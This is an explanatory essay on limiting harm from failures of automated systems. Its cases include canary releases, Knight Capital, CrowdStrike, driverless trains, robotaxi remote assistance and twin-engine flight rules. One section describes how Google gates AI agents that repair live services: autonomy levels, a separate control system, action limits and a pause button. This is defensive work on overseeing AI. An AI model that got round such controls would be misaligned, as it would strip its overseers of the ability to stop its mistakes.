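**deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × lethal area × people per unit of area**

The lethal area is the ground on which a falling drone would hit someone. For the Predator B, a military drone of nearly five tonnes, their results imply about 650 square metres. The draft allowed it one crash from system failures per 100,000 hours. Their benchmark was the rate at which small crewed aircraft in the United States kill people on the ground, 8.4 deaths per 100 million flight hours. The first and last densities below are illustrative.

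| Area | People per km² | Deaths per crash | Deaths per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.01 | 0.0000065 | 0.0065 |
| Farmland at the threshold | 12.9 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| City | 5,000 | 3.3 | 3,300 |

Under the same rule, the drone is over a thousand times safer in the desert than the benchmark and almost 400 times more dangerous in the city. Clothier and Wu found that all four types of drone they examined met the benchmark over more than 99% of Australia's land, but that at least 89% of Australians lived in the remaining area. Over the emptiest areas, the draft was up to a million times stricter than necessary, which would have forced operators to buy and carry equipment that protected almost nobody.

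The model overestimates the danger in cities because it assumes that everyone in the lethal area dies and ignores the shelter buildings provide. But even with a plausible allowance for shelter, no single failure rate would suit both desert and city. Clothier and Wu recommended approving an aircraft together with the area where it will fly. Permits that restrict robotaxis to named areas can limit the harm from a failure in the same way. EASA also took location into account for air taxis. Vincent reports that it planned to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to those carrying passengers over congested areas.

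The draft had two other weaknesses. It kept the assumption that systems cause 10% of accidents, although a drone's software does much of the pilot's work and pilots cause most accidents in crewed aircraft. It also divided the total risk equally among 100 failure conditions, as is done for airliners, although several drones may depend on one ground station. If ten drones depend on the same station, one failure there can cause ten crashes.

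### Releasing software in stages

Companies that run online services can choose how many people a new version reaches. This is valuable because most of Google's service incidents begin with a change to a program or its settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for the engineers who keep its services running. The chapter describes a "canary" release, named after the birds that warned coal miners of poisonous gas. It typically works as follows:

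1. Engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a typical share of 1% or less.
2. They choose a control group that still runs the old version. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a widely used release tool, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time, with the same size and traffic, so that only the version differs.
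3. Software compares the two groups on a few measures that matter to users, such as failed requests and slow responses.
4. If the new version does about as well, engineers widen the release and compare again. If it does worse, they carry out a rollback, which means returning to the previous version.

Comparing the service before and after a release is less reliable, because traffic on a Monday differs from traffic on a Sunday even when the software hasn't changed. Google also advises testing only one release at a time, because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem.

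An error budget limits the total harm that releases may do. A service that aims to answer 99.9% of requests has a budget of 0.1% failed requests, and each faulty release uses up some of it. A team that has used up its budget for the month normally stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a minute, each from a different person. A faulty version fails on 20% of requests, and engineers take 30 minutes to notice and roll it back. A 99.9% target allows about 4.3 million failed requests in a 30-day month.

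| Share of traffic on the new version | People who use it in 30 minutes | People harmed | Share of the month's error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 6,000 | 0.14% |
| 10% | 300,000 | 60,000 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 3 million | 600,000 | 14% |

Eight such releases to everyone would exceed the month's budget, whereas at 1% it would take more than 700.

Google also assumes equal detection times in its example, but a fault can be harder to detect in a small trial. At 1% of traffic, the faulty version raises the error rate of the whole service by only 0.2 percentage points, which engineers could mistake for normal variation, so they need separate error rates for the old and new versions. Even with slower detection, the small release is usually much safer, because the fault would have to go unnoticed for 50 hours at 1% to harm as many people as it does in half an hour at 100%.

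### When the first stage is too small

A trial reveals nothing if the fault never occurs in it. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3/*f* requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a fault that affects a fraction *f* of requests. The smallest useful share of traffic is therefore

**3 ÷ (f × total requests during the trial)**

The service above handles three million requests in 30 minutes. For a fault that affects one request in 10,000, the smallest useful share of traffic is 3 ÷ (0.0001 × 3,000,000) = 1%. With 0.1% of traffic, the trial would have a 74% chance of missing the fault. A service with 100 requests a minute would send 30 requests to a 1% trial over the same 30 minutes, so the trial could easily miss a fault that affected one request in 20.

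These figures assume that a single failure is enough to identify the fault. If the old version also fails on 0.1% of requests, engineers have to detect an increase in the failure rate. For an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled to 0.2%, each version needs about 24,000 requests, which takes 24 minutes at 1% of traffic. Detecting a rise to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million requests per version, or more than a day at the same share of traffic.

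Google's solution is to check for crashes and failed requests in a small first stage, then for subtler problems in later stages that receive more traffic. Some faults will still get through, because they appear only under heavy load or take longer to develop than the trial lasts. Rollback can fix a slow website, but it cannot undo every kind of harm, such as a leak of personal data by the new version.

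Evidence on how many incidents canary releases prevent is limited. Google Cloud reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The estimate is Waze's own and appears on a supplier's website, but it is plausible because canary releases can prevent only failures caused by a release.

### Knight Capital

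Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, installed new software in stages and still lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the company's settlement with the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The stages reduced the number of servers running the code at first, but they provided no evidence of how it would behave in use, because it could not process real orders for the programme before 1 August.

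The missed server still contained an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. It turned 212 orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

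Knight's staff could have noticed the error before the market opened, because its systems had sent them 97 emails mentioning it, the first almost an hour and a half before the open. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up on a screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

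The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop trading. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Even an automatic stop set at 100 times the limit would have halted trading in under a minute and a half and, if losses built up steadily, kept them to about $14 million.

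Rollback made the problem worse. While trying to find the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, and incoming orders then activated it there too. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle the system's current inputs.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. That check would have taken little effort, but it would have prevented only this mistake, while an automatic limit on trading would have reduced the damage from many others.

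### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update disabled millions of them, and Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers at airlines, hospitals and banks were already failing.

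The update gave CrowdStrike's software instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update format had 21 fields, but the program on each computer supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new update required a specific value there, so the program tried to read it from memory it should not have accessed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

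CrowdStrike had checked the update with a separate program, but this validator also assumed that computers would supply 21 values. In an earlier review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it sent out the update because it had tested the format in March, it trusted the validator, and previous updates had worked. Those successes were weak evidence because none of the previous updates had used the part that failed.

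CrowdStrike sent the update to customers without a staged release. If it had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. Because the fault crashed computers almost immediately, a trial on a few hundred would probably have revealed it. CrowdStrike now releases these updates to successive groups of computers, waiting before each expansion, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

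Attackers may already be using the technique that such an update detects, so delaying the update can leave customers exposed for longer. In an emergency, this could justify a faster release. But the two updates of 19 July extended detection of a type of attack that CrowdStrike had been covering since March, so delaying them for a short trial would probably have added little risk.

The damage lasted much longer than the 78 minutes because withdrawing the file from CrowdStrike's servers did not repair computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them individually. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

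### Why copies of a program fail together

Human operators rarely all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a cashier who makes a serious mistake one day in 1,000. On average one shop a day has a problem, and the chance that all 1,000 have one on the same day is practically zero. If all the shops instead use the same program, and it meets a situation that it handles wrongly one day in 1,000, the average is still one shop a day, but every shop fails on the same day, on average once every 1,000 days (nearly three years), with no failures in between.

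Simultaneous failures do more damage because the number of people who can repair them is limited. If a company has 50 technicians and each needs 15 minutes to repair a computer, a single crash stops one employee from working for 15 minutes. If 10,000 computers crash together, the technicians need 50 hours to repair them all, and the average employee waits about 25 hours. Each computer fails once in both cases, but the average outage is 100 times longer when they crash together.

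People can also fail together, as when thousands of New York lift operators stopped work on the same day in 1945. Operators who learned the same wrong procedure may all repeat it. But they usually differ enough in experience and attention that some notice a problem others miss. Copies of one program, however, make the same error, as the two guidance computers on Ariane 5 did.

Identical copies also have an advantage, because a company can correct a fault in all of them with the same fix. Staged release keeps much of that benefit but updates only some copies at first, so if the new version fails, most of the service is still running the old one.

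### AI acting on live systems

Google now lets AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal, repair some of its live services. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other Google reliability engineers warn that an agent's speed and scale can make its mistakes do damage far more widely, and much faster, than a human operator's.

The scale has five levels of autonomy, from 0 to 4. At level 2, the agent investigates a problem and proposes a solution, but a person must approve it, so the operation is still manual. At level 3, the agent acts without approval on well-defined kinds of incident and often notifies staff. At level 4, it would manage a whole incident, changing its plan as it went. The scale has no separate level for an agent that is free to act while a person continuously watches it, so it goes almost directly from manual operation to exception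 oversight.

Google's agent, AI Operator, works at two of these levels. It needs approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents. After each action it waits to see whether the problem is fixed, and it calls a person if it cannot find the cause. Developers of other AI agents often limit damage by running the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments with no access to anything important, but an agent that repairs live services has to be able to change them.

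A common repair is to redirect traffic away from a faulty group of servers. Whether this is safe depends on how busy the other groups are. If five groups are each running at 60% of capacity, removing one raises the other four to 75%, and removing two raises the other three to 100%. If all five are running at 85%, removing one would push the rest to 106%, and the overload could bring them all down.

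Google therefore requires the agent to send such changes as requests to a separate control system, which checks spare capacity, simulates the action and looks for other changes in progress. Limits on the number of actions stop an agent that is repeating a mistake. If the risk looks unusually high, the control system withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and requires a person to approve the change. Staff can also press a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

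These limits apply to people as well as agents, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues want no tool to be able to take down Google's services by itself, whoever is using it. This resembles the aviation rule against catastrophic single failures. Both reduce the harm from a mistake even if no one knows how often mistakes happen. That is particularly useful here, because the researchers report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents but give no error rate for its actions.

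Every agent depends on the control system, so a mistake in it could let the same harmful action through everywhere. CrowdStrike's validator failed because it shared a false assumption with the update it was checking. Google tries to avoid a similar problem in software development by keeping the AI that writes a program separate from the AI that writes its tests. This should prevent some shared errors, but two AI systems built on the same model may still misunderstand an instruction in the same way.

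AI-written code also makes staged release harder, because engineers have more versions to test. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that more than 80% of service releases at CloudKitchens, a food-delivery kitchen company, go through a canary. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credited to careful human inspection, but they wanted protection in case it did.

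Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect a fourfold increase in code changes to make waiting periods a bottleneck. Suppose a team tests 20 releases a day, one at a time, for an hour each. At 80 releases a day, each test could last at most 18 minutes. With 1,000 requests a minute, an hour-long test would reliably reveal faults that affect as few as one in 20,000 requests, while an 18-minute test would reliably reveal only those that affect at least one in 6,000. Sending more traffic to each test would restore the number of requests, but would not help find a fault that takes an hour to appear.

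Rollback becomes harder too. If engineers discover a fault after 30 more changes have been released, returning to the last good version also removes those 30, perhaps including a security fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switches that turn off individual features, and AI systems that quickly write a correction. A switch is safer if engineers have tested the service with that feature off, because a hurried correction is a new release that needs its own trial.

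## Equipment and staff that take over the operator's duties

To limit the damage from a failure, a person or device has to detect it and a person has to deal with the consequences. On a conventional metro the driver does both, by watching the track and doors and by being on the train when it breaks down. A company that removes the driver has to replace each of these duties separately, as well as the driving itself, which is usually the easiest to replace.

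### What a metro driver does

| Driver's duty | What takes it over | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the train ahead | Signalling that tracks every train | Faulty equipment may lose track of a train |
| Watching for people and objects on the track | Platform doors or platform-edge sensors, and a contact bar on the train | Doors protect only the stations |
| Checking that nobody is caught in the doors | Sensors in the doors and in the gap beside the train | Sensors can miss thin objects, such as a strap |
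| Getting a broken-down train moving | Remote resets, and roving staff who can drive it by hand | Staff need time to reach the train |
| Informing and evacuating passengers | Cameras, intercoms, loudspeakers and roving staff | Passengers may leave before staff arrive |

Automatic signalling can keep trains a safe distance apart better than a driver watching the track. On Line 1 in Paris, each train reports its position by radio. Trackside computers work out how far ahead the line is clear and send that limit to the train, which brakes automatically if it is going too fast to stop in time. A train travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 1 metre per second every second needs about 140 metres to stop, which is often farther than a driver can see in a curved tunnel.

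A driver watching the track also gives only limited protection. A train entering a station at 40 km/h travels about 68 metres before it stops if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes slow it by 1.2 metres per second every second, so even an alert driver cannot save someone who falls 50 metres ahead. Platform doors prevent such falls. Lyon's Line D, which has no platform doors, uses infrared beams that stop the trains when something crosses the platform edge. Many driverless trains also have a bar in front of the wheels that triggers the emergency brake, but only after it hits an obstacle.

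RATP installed this equipment on Line 1 before it removed the drivers. It finished the platform doors several months before driverless service began, working mostly at night so the line could stay open. During the changeover, driverless trains shared the track with driver-operated ones.

People still have to handle breakdowns and evacuations. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes the staffing of the Seaside Line, a small driverless line in Yokohama. Three dispatchers run the 10.8 km line from a control room. Two watch the trains and platforms on screens, and the third watches the power supply and other equipment. They can stop any train, operate the platform gates and speak to passengers, but only three stations have staff. If a train is stranded anywhere else, someone has to travel to it.

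### Washington's Red Line

Washington's Metro has already restored automatic driving with an operator in the cab, so the $913 million it plans to spend on its Red Line will go largely toward equipment that takes over the operator's other duties. According to Streetsblog USA, the board approved the project in April 2026. It includes platform doors at all 27 stations and new signalling in three rail yards and on the trains. The doors will be 5 feet 7 inches (1.7 metres) high, enough to stop people falling or walking onto the track but not to stop someone throwing an object over them. Metro expects to install the system between 2030 and 2034. It does not yet have funding to do the same on its other five lines.

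*Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the local union, which represents about 8,500 Metro employees, considers full automation premature. The union wants Metro to deal first with about $15 billion of repairs, and is worried about jobs and about passengers' safety without an operator. In KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, warns that passengers would have to evacuate themselves in a system with an electrified third rail.

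The distance between stations gives a rough estimate of how long passengers on a stopped train might wait for help. The Red Line is 32 miles long, and its stations are about 2 km apart on average. If Metro kept trained staff at every station, a train stopped halfway between two of them would be 1 km from the nearest, or 12 minutes on foot. With staff at every third station, the longest walk would be about 3 km, or 36 minutes, though staff could cover some of it by road or on another train. An operator is already on the train. One person can give only limited help on a full eight-car train, but can find out what is wrong, tell passengers to stay on board and ask the control room to cut the power.

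Samuelsen's objection is therefore strong if nobody is on the train, and much weaker if an attendant is. Metro doesn't seem to have settled whether there will be one. Streetsblog USA describes the operator becoming an attendant who is no longer confined to the cab, while Ryan reports that automation could eliminate the need for operators. KSL says that trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033, which could happen with or without an attendant. London's driverless Docklands trains carry a member of staff who travels with the passengers and can drive if necessary. This largely meets the objection, but gives up most of the saving in wages.

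The union's argument about repairs may be the stronger one. A line without operators depends more on its equipment, and the Red Line's 2009 collision, which killed nine people, resulted from a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart.

Supporters point to Honolulu, whose driverless line opened in 2023. Its project director told the Associated Press that automation had not caused any crashes or injuries, and that a person is more likely than a machine to overlook an open door. The argument about doors is plausible, but three years on one new, elevated line provide little evidence about how passengers in an old tunnel would fare in an emergency.

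### The Yokohama train that ran the wrong way

The Seaside Line had run without drivers since 1994. On the evening of 1 June 2019, one of its trains left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the track at about 25 km/h. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to one broken wire. Two wires told the motors which way to turn, one for outbound journeys and one for inbound. The outbound wire had rubbed against a steel edge until its insulation wore through, and it broke during the train's previous outbound journey. The accident then developed in four steps:

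1. The train finished that journey normally, because its motor controller kept the last direction it had received if neither wire carried a signal.
2. It returned to Shin-Sugita using the inbound wire, which was undamaged.
3. The station's computer told the train to go outbound. The outbound wire was dead, so the motor controller received no new direction and kept the old one, inbound.
4. Equipment on the train reported to the station that the direction was correctly set. It was reading a different wire, which showed only which end of the train was now the front. The station then told the train to depart.

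The original design would have reported the state of the two wires that controlled the motors. The designers changed it because a train that slightly overshoots its stopping point backs up on its own. As it does, its motors run backwards while its assigned direction stays the same, so the two signals would have disagreed and produced an error. Reporting the other wire prevented these false errors but also removed the signal that would have revealed the fault.

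The board found no function that could have detected the train's reversal. The dispatchers had no warning before the train departed, and it crashed about eight seconds later. A driver would probably have prevented the crash. At the train's average acceleration, a driver in the front cab who braked three seconds after it began to move backwards would have stopped it within about 7 metres, and the buffers were 24 metres away.

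The replacement for the driver covered the listed tasks but not noticing that the train is going the wrong way, which nobody would think to list. The board concluded that the railway, the train's manufacturer and the makers of its devices had not properly agreed on the design or looked hard enough for hazards beforehand. The train had passed an inspection on 21 May, but the wire was among about 340 in a cramped compartment, and the manufacturer's checklists had no item for the wiring there.

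After the crash, a passenger used the alarm button, and station staff boarded within about three minutes. They let people out through a platform gate that happened to line up with a train door. But Shin-Sugita was one of the three staffed stations, and help would have taken longer at most other stations. The accident shows that a check must measure what the machine is doing, because a check of its instructions can pass while the machine does the opposite. But one accident without deaths in 25 years does not show that driverless trains are more dangerous than trains with drivers, who also make mistakes.

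### Engine rooms without a watch

Ships' engineers used to keep watch in the engine room around the clock, but many cargo ships now leave it empty for part of the day, usually at night. The *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, starts from what the absent engineer can no longer see, smell, touch or hear. It counts an engine room as unattended even if someone supervises it from a control room, unless that person can see the machinery properly and somebody inspects it at intervals.

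The main international treaty on ship safety, known as SOLAS, made similar rules binding from 1984. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1984) reproduces them. A ship may leave its engine room unattended only if it is as safe as one with people there, and it must carry documents to prove its fitness. The main requirements are:

- **Fire.** Detectors must sense a fire quickly in any part of the space, and their alarm must look and sound different from all others. Heat detectors alone are generally not enough. Large engines also need a way to detect oil mist or overheating bearings, because oil mist can explode.
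- **Flooding.** Sensors must detect water collecting at the bottom of the ship. If pumps start automatically, the crew must also get a warning when the pumps run more often than normal, since a pump that copes with a leak would otherwise hide it.
- **Power.** If the ship normally runs on one generator and it fails, a standby must start, connect itself and restart essential equipment in the right order. Other essential machines with standbys must also switch over automatically. Each changeover triggers an alarm, so that the crew know they have lost a backup.
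- **Alarms.** A fault must sound an alarm in the control room, in the engineers' public rooms and in at least one engineer's cabin. The officer on the bridge gets one too if the fault needs attention there. If nobody responds within a limited time, a general alarm calls the engineers.

The last rule is there in case the person on duty is asleep or has missed the signal. Knight Capital's 97 emails had no such follow-up, and nobody read them in time.

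Under SOLAS, dangerous faults must shut down the affected machinery, but the main propulsion may stop automatically only if it would otherwise suffer serious damage, break down completely or explode. A driverless train can usually stop safely, whereas a large ship that loses power in a narrow channel may run aground.

The IMO recommendation also says the equipment should prove reliable during the ship's initial operation, with people still in the engine room, before the authorities allow the room to be left empty. The ship must carry enough crew to resume keeping watch if an essential alarm or control fails. The main advantage of ships over driverless trains and cars is that the engineers are nearby even when off watch. DNV GL's *Unattended machinery spaces*, guidance from a company that inspects ships, adds an annual survey to check that the essential sensors and alarms still work.

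### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has nobody on board who can take over, so its company employs people elsewhere to help when it is unsure what to do. In 2026 the American senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how this works, and the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published several of their replies. Waymo's describes the process:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request.
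2. Software passes the request to an available assistant who is certified to handle that type.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car decides whether to follow the advice, and the assistant returns to the pool.

A Waymo car keeps control while it consults a human assistant, and an exchange typically takes seconds. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant answers. The assistants don't watch any car continuously, so this is exception oversight. A separate American team handles collisions, the police and towing.

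Signals typically take about 0.15 seconds to travel between a Waymo car and a remote assistant in the United States, and 0.25 seconds to or from the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants work. That delay would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, since a car at 30 miles an hour covers more than 3 metres in a quarter of a second. It matters much less for advice, because the car does its own braking and steering. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

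Wrong advice can still cause harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the investigation report from Senator Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All the companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

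The number of assistants at work at any moment is, on average,

**cars × minutes per request ÷ minutes between requests from each car**

If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every ten hours, an average of 1,000 × 1 ÷ 600, or about 1.7, need help at any moment, so two assistants could in principle serve the whole fleet. If each car needs help every ten minutes, the average is 1,000 × 1 ÷ 10, or 100.

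These are minimum figures, because requests arrive unevenly. By standard queueing formulas, two assistants for the first fleet would leave an average wait of over two minutes, which is a long time for a car to block a junction. The last column below shows how many assistants would keep the average wait under three seconds.

| Each car needs a minute of help | Assistants busy on average | Assistants needed for short waits |
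|---|---|---|
| Every 10 hours | 1.7 | 4 |
| Every hour | 17 | 22 |
| Every 10 minutes | 100 | 108 |

Large pools of remote staff need proportionally less spare capacity, since random peaks in demand from different cars tend to cancel out. But this holds only if the cars need help independently. The weak point of remote assistance is correlated exceptions, the staffing equivalent of common-cause failures, in which one event causes many cars to need help at once.

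Suppose a company with 1,000 cars has four assistants, plenty for a normal day, and a power cut makes every car need help after ten minutes of driving. At first the cars send 100 requests a minute and the assistants answer four. Each car that gets help drives for another ten minutes, then stops again. Half the fleet is stuck within eight minutes. Eventually only about 4 × 10 = 40 cars are moving at any time, and the other 960 each wait about four hours. Each extra assistant would keep only ten more cars moving, so calling in a few more would barely help.

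### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what followed to California's regulator. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours its cars coped by treating dark junctions as four-way stops. The cars sometimes sent requests to an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above its usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

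Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars in the affected area stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without help. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both describe the stops as over 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with people retrieving it.

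Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, they could keep up as long as each car asked no more than once every 43 minutes. Their workload on the day is harder to reconstruct. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. If every crossing had needed a minute of help, the crossings would have occupied about 11 assistants on average over the 11 hours. If half of them had fallen within one hour, they would have occupied 58 assistants during that hour, leaving 12 of the 70 for other cities and other kinds of request.

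The average load was therefore well within Waymo's capacity, but the peak may not have been. Waymo has not published hourly figures, and several other things could have made the queue worse. Requests can go only to assistants certified for them, and a crowded junction without lights probably takes longer than usual to judge. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach an assistant. Waymo's depots lost power too.

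Outsiders cannot tell how often the cars need help, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Staffing figures give only an upper limit. If 70 assistants were always busy with one-minute requests, they could answer one for every 6 miles driven at 4 million miles a week, but the true rate could be a small fraction of that.

Stopping to wait is sensible for a single car that can't tell how to proceed, but when many cars do it at the same junctions, they block the road, sometimes for each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, pointed out that staff may need to free these cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. The transportation authority found that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation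 fire.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reports that emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. To meet that standard during a disaster, a company needs enough phone staff for its worst day, when the event that stalls its cars also causes a surge in calls.

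Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had known about dark signals for hours before it suspended the service, which supports his view. But the rule that made cars request confirmation was also a design choice. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

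Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the formula, this lengthens the time between requests, which costs much less than employing assistants for a peak that may come once a year. One person can answer for hundreds of cars because correlated questions tend to have the same answer. A mistake can therefore have wider effects than an assistant misjudging one junction, since wrongly marking a district as blacked out could change how every Waymo car in it behaves.

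The fire department and the emergency managers also asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, so that cars would stay away from a fire without a phone call. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representative said he could not commit to this.

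## Permission granted in steps

Regulators and companies usually hand over control in stages separated by gates. A gate is a condition that a system must meet before it gets more freedom, such as a wider operating domain or less human checking. Each gate has to specify what people measure, over how much use, who judges the result, and what the system may do after passing.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

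The clearest numerical example comes from aircraft engines rather than automation. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but the crew must then head for the nearest suitable airport, and if the other engine fails on the way, they may have to ditch in the sea. Regulators therefore limit how far such aircraft may fly from an airport, measured in minutes of flight on one engine in still air.

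The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit on flying far from an airport to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there was a landing field at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 regulators limited aircraft with two or three engines to routes within 60 minutes of an airport, and in 1964 they exempted those with three. As jet engines became more reliable, airlines asked to fly farther from airports. For these extended operations, known as ETOPS, the FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 (FAA, 2007).

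The manufacturer needs approval for each combination of aircraft and engine, and each airline needs its own approval to fly it. The table combines the current engine limits from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* with the experience the FAA's guidance required of airlines before 2007.

| Furthest from an airport | Highest rate of engine shutdowns in flight | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|
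| 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes |

Before the FAA considers the shutdown rate, the world fleet of that aircraft type must have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours, although the FAA may accept fewer with other good evidence. Thirty aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would reach that total in about a year. At the 180-minute limit, 250,000 hours would produce five shutdowns on average. Five shutdowns are enough for a rough estimate of the true rate, which would probably be between 0.006 and 0.047 per 1,000 hours. Engineers can estimate the rate this way because shutdowns, unlike accidents in fog landings, are fairly common and seldom hurt anybody.

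The danger comes from losing both engines. If *r* is the chance that an engine fails in an hour, the chance of losing one engine on a flight and the other during the diversion is roughly

**(2 × flight hours × r) × (diversion hours × r)**

On a ten-hour flight at the 120-minute limit, the risk is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million. At the 180-minute limit it is 0.0004 × 0.00006, or about one in 42 million. The risk falls to about a quarter even though the aircraft may fly 50% further from help, because the formula multiplies by the failure rate twice and by the distance only once.

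The formula assumes that the engines fail independently. In January 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power within seconds of each other on the approach to Heathrow, because ice in the fuel system had restricted the flow to both. The aircraft landed short of the runway and everyone survived. No shutdown rate would have predicted this common-cause failure. Airlines also need special procedures for working on both engines, to reduce the chance that one mechanic makes the same mistake twice.

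The FAA has always required more than reliable engines for these flights. The aircraft needs three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines have to check the weather and the firefighting services at the airports they might divert to. These conditions matter because crews also divert for fires, sick passengers and loss of cabin pressure. Boeing counted 73 losses of cabin pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines. In 2007 the FAA extended many of the rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines that fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

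Monthly ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 in 1985 to over 30,000 in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA credits its requirements with much of the improvement. The requirements probably helped, but engine makers also had strong commercial reasons to make reliable engines.

### Approval before there is a record

Waiting for 250,000 engine-hours keeps a new aircraft off the routes that its buyers want it for. For the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, the FAA introduced a route called "early ETOPS", in which design work and testing replace service experience. The manufacturer has to:

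1. identify the relevant faults on its earlier aircraft and show how it has prevented them on the new one;
2. design the engine installation to achieve the same shutdown rates, 0.02 or 0.01 per 1,000 hours;
3. run the engine through a long test, then take it apart and inspect it;
4. fly the aircraft on simulated long routes, including diversions of the maximum length on one engine;
5. report and correct every significant problem, both during development and in early service.

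These tests cannot demonstrate the shutdown rate. By the rule of three, showing a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours would take 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. Early ETOPS instead relies on engineers finding and removing the causes of shutdowns. This works well for causes they have seen before but less well for new ones, so reporting continues after approval.

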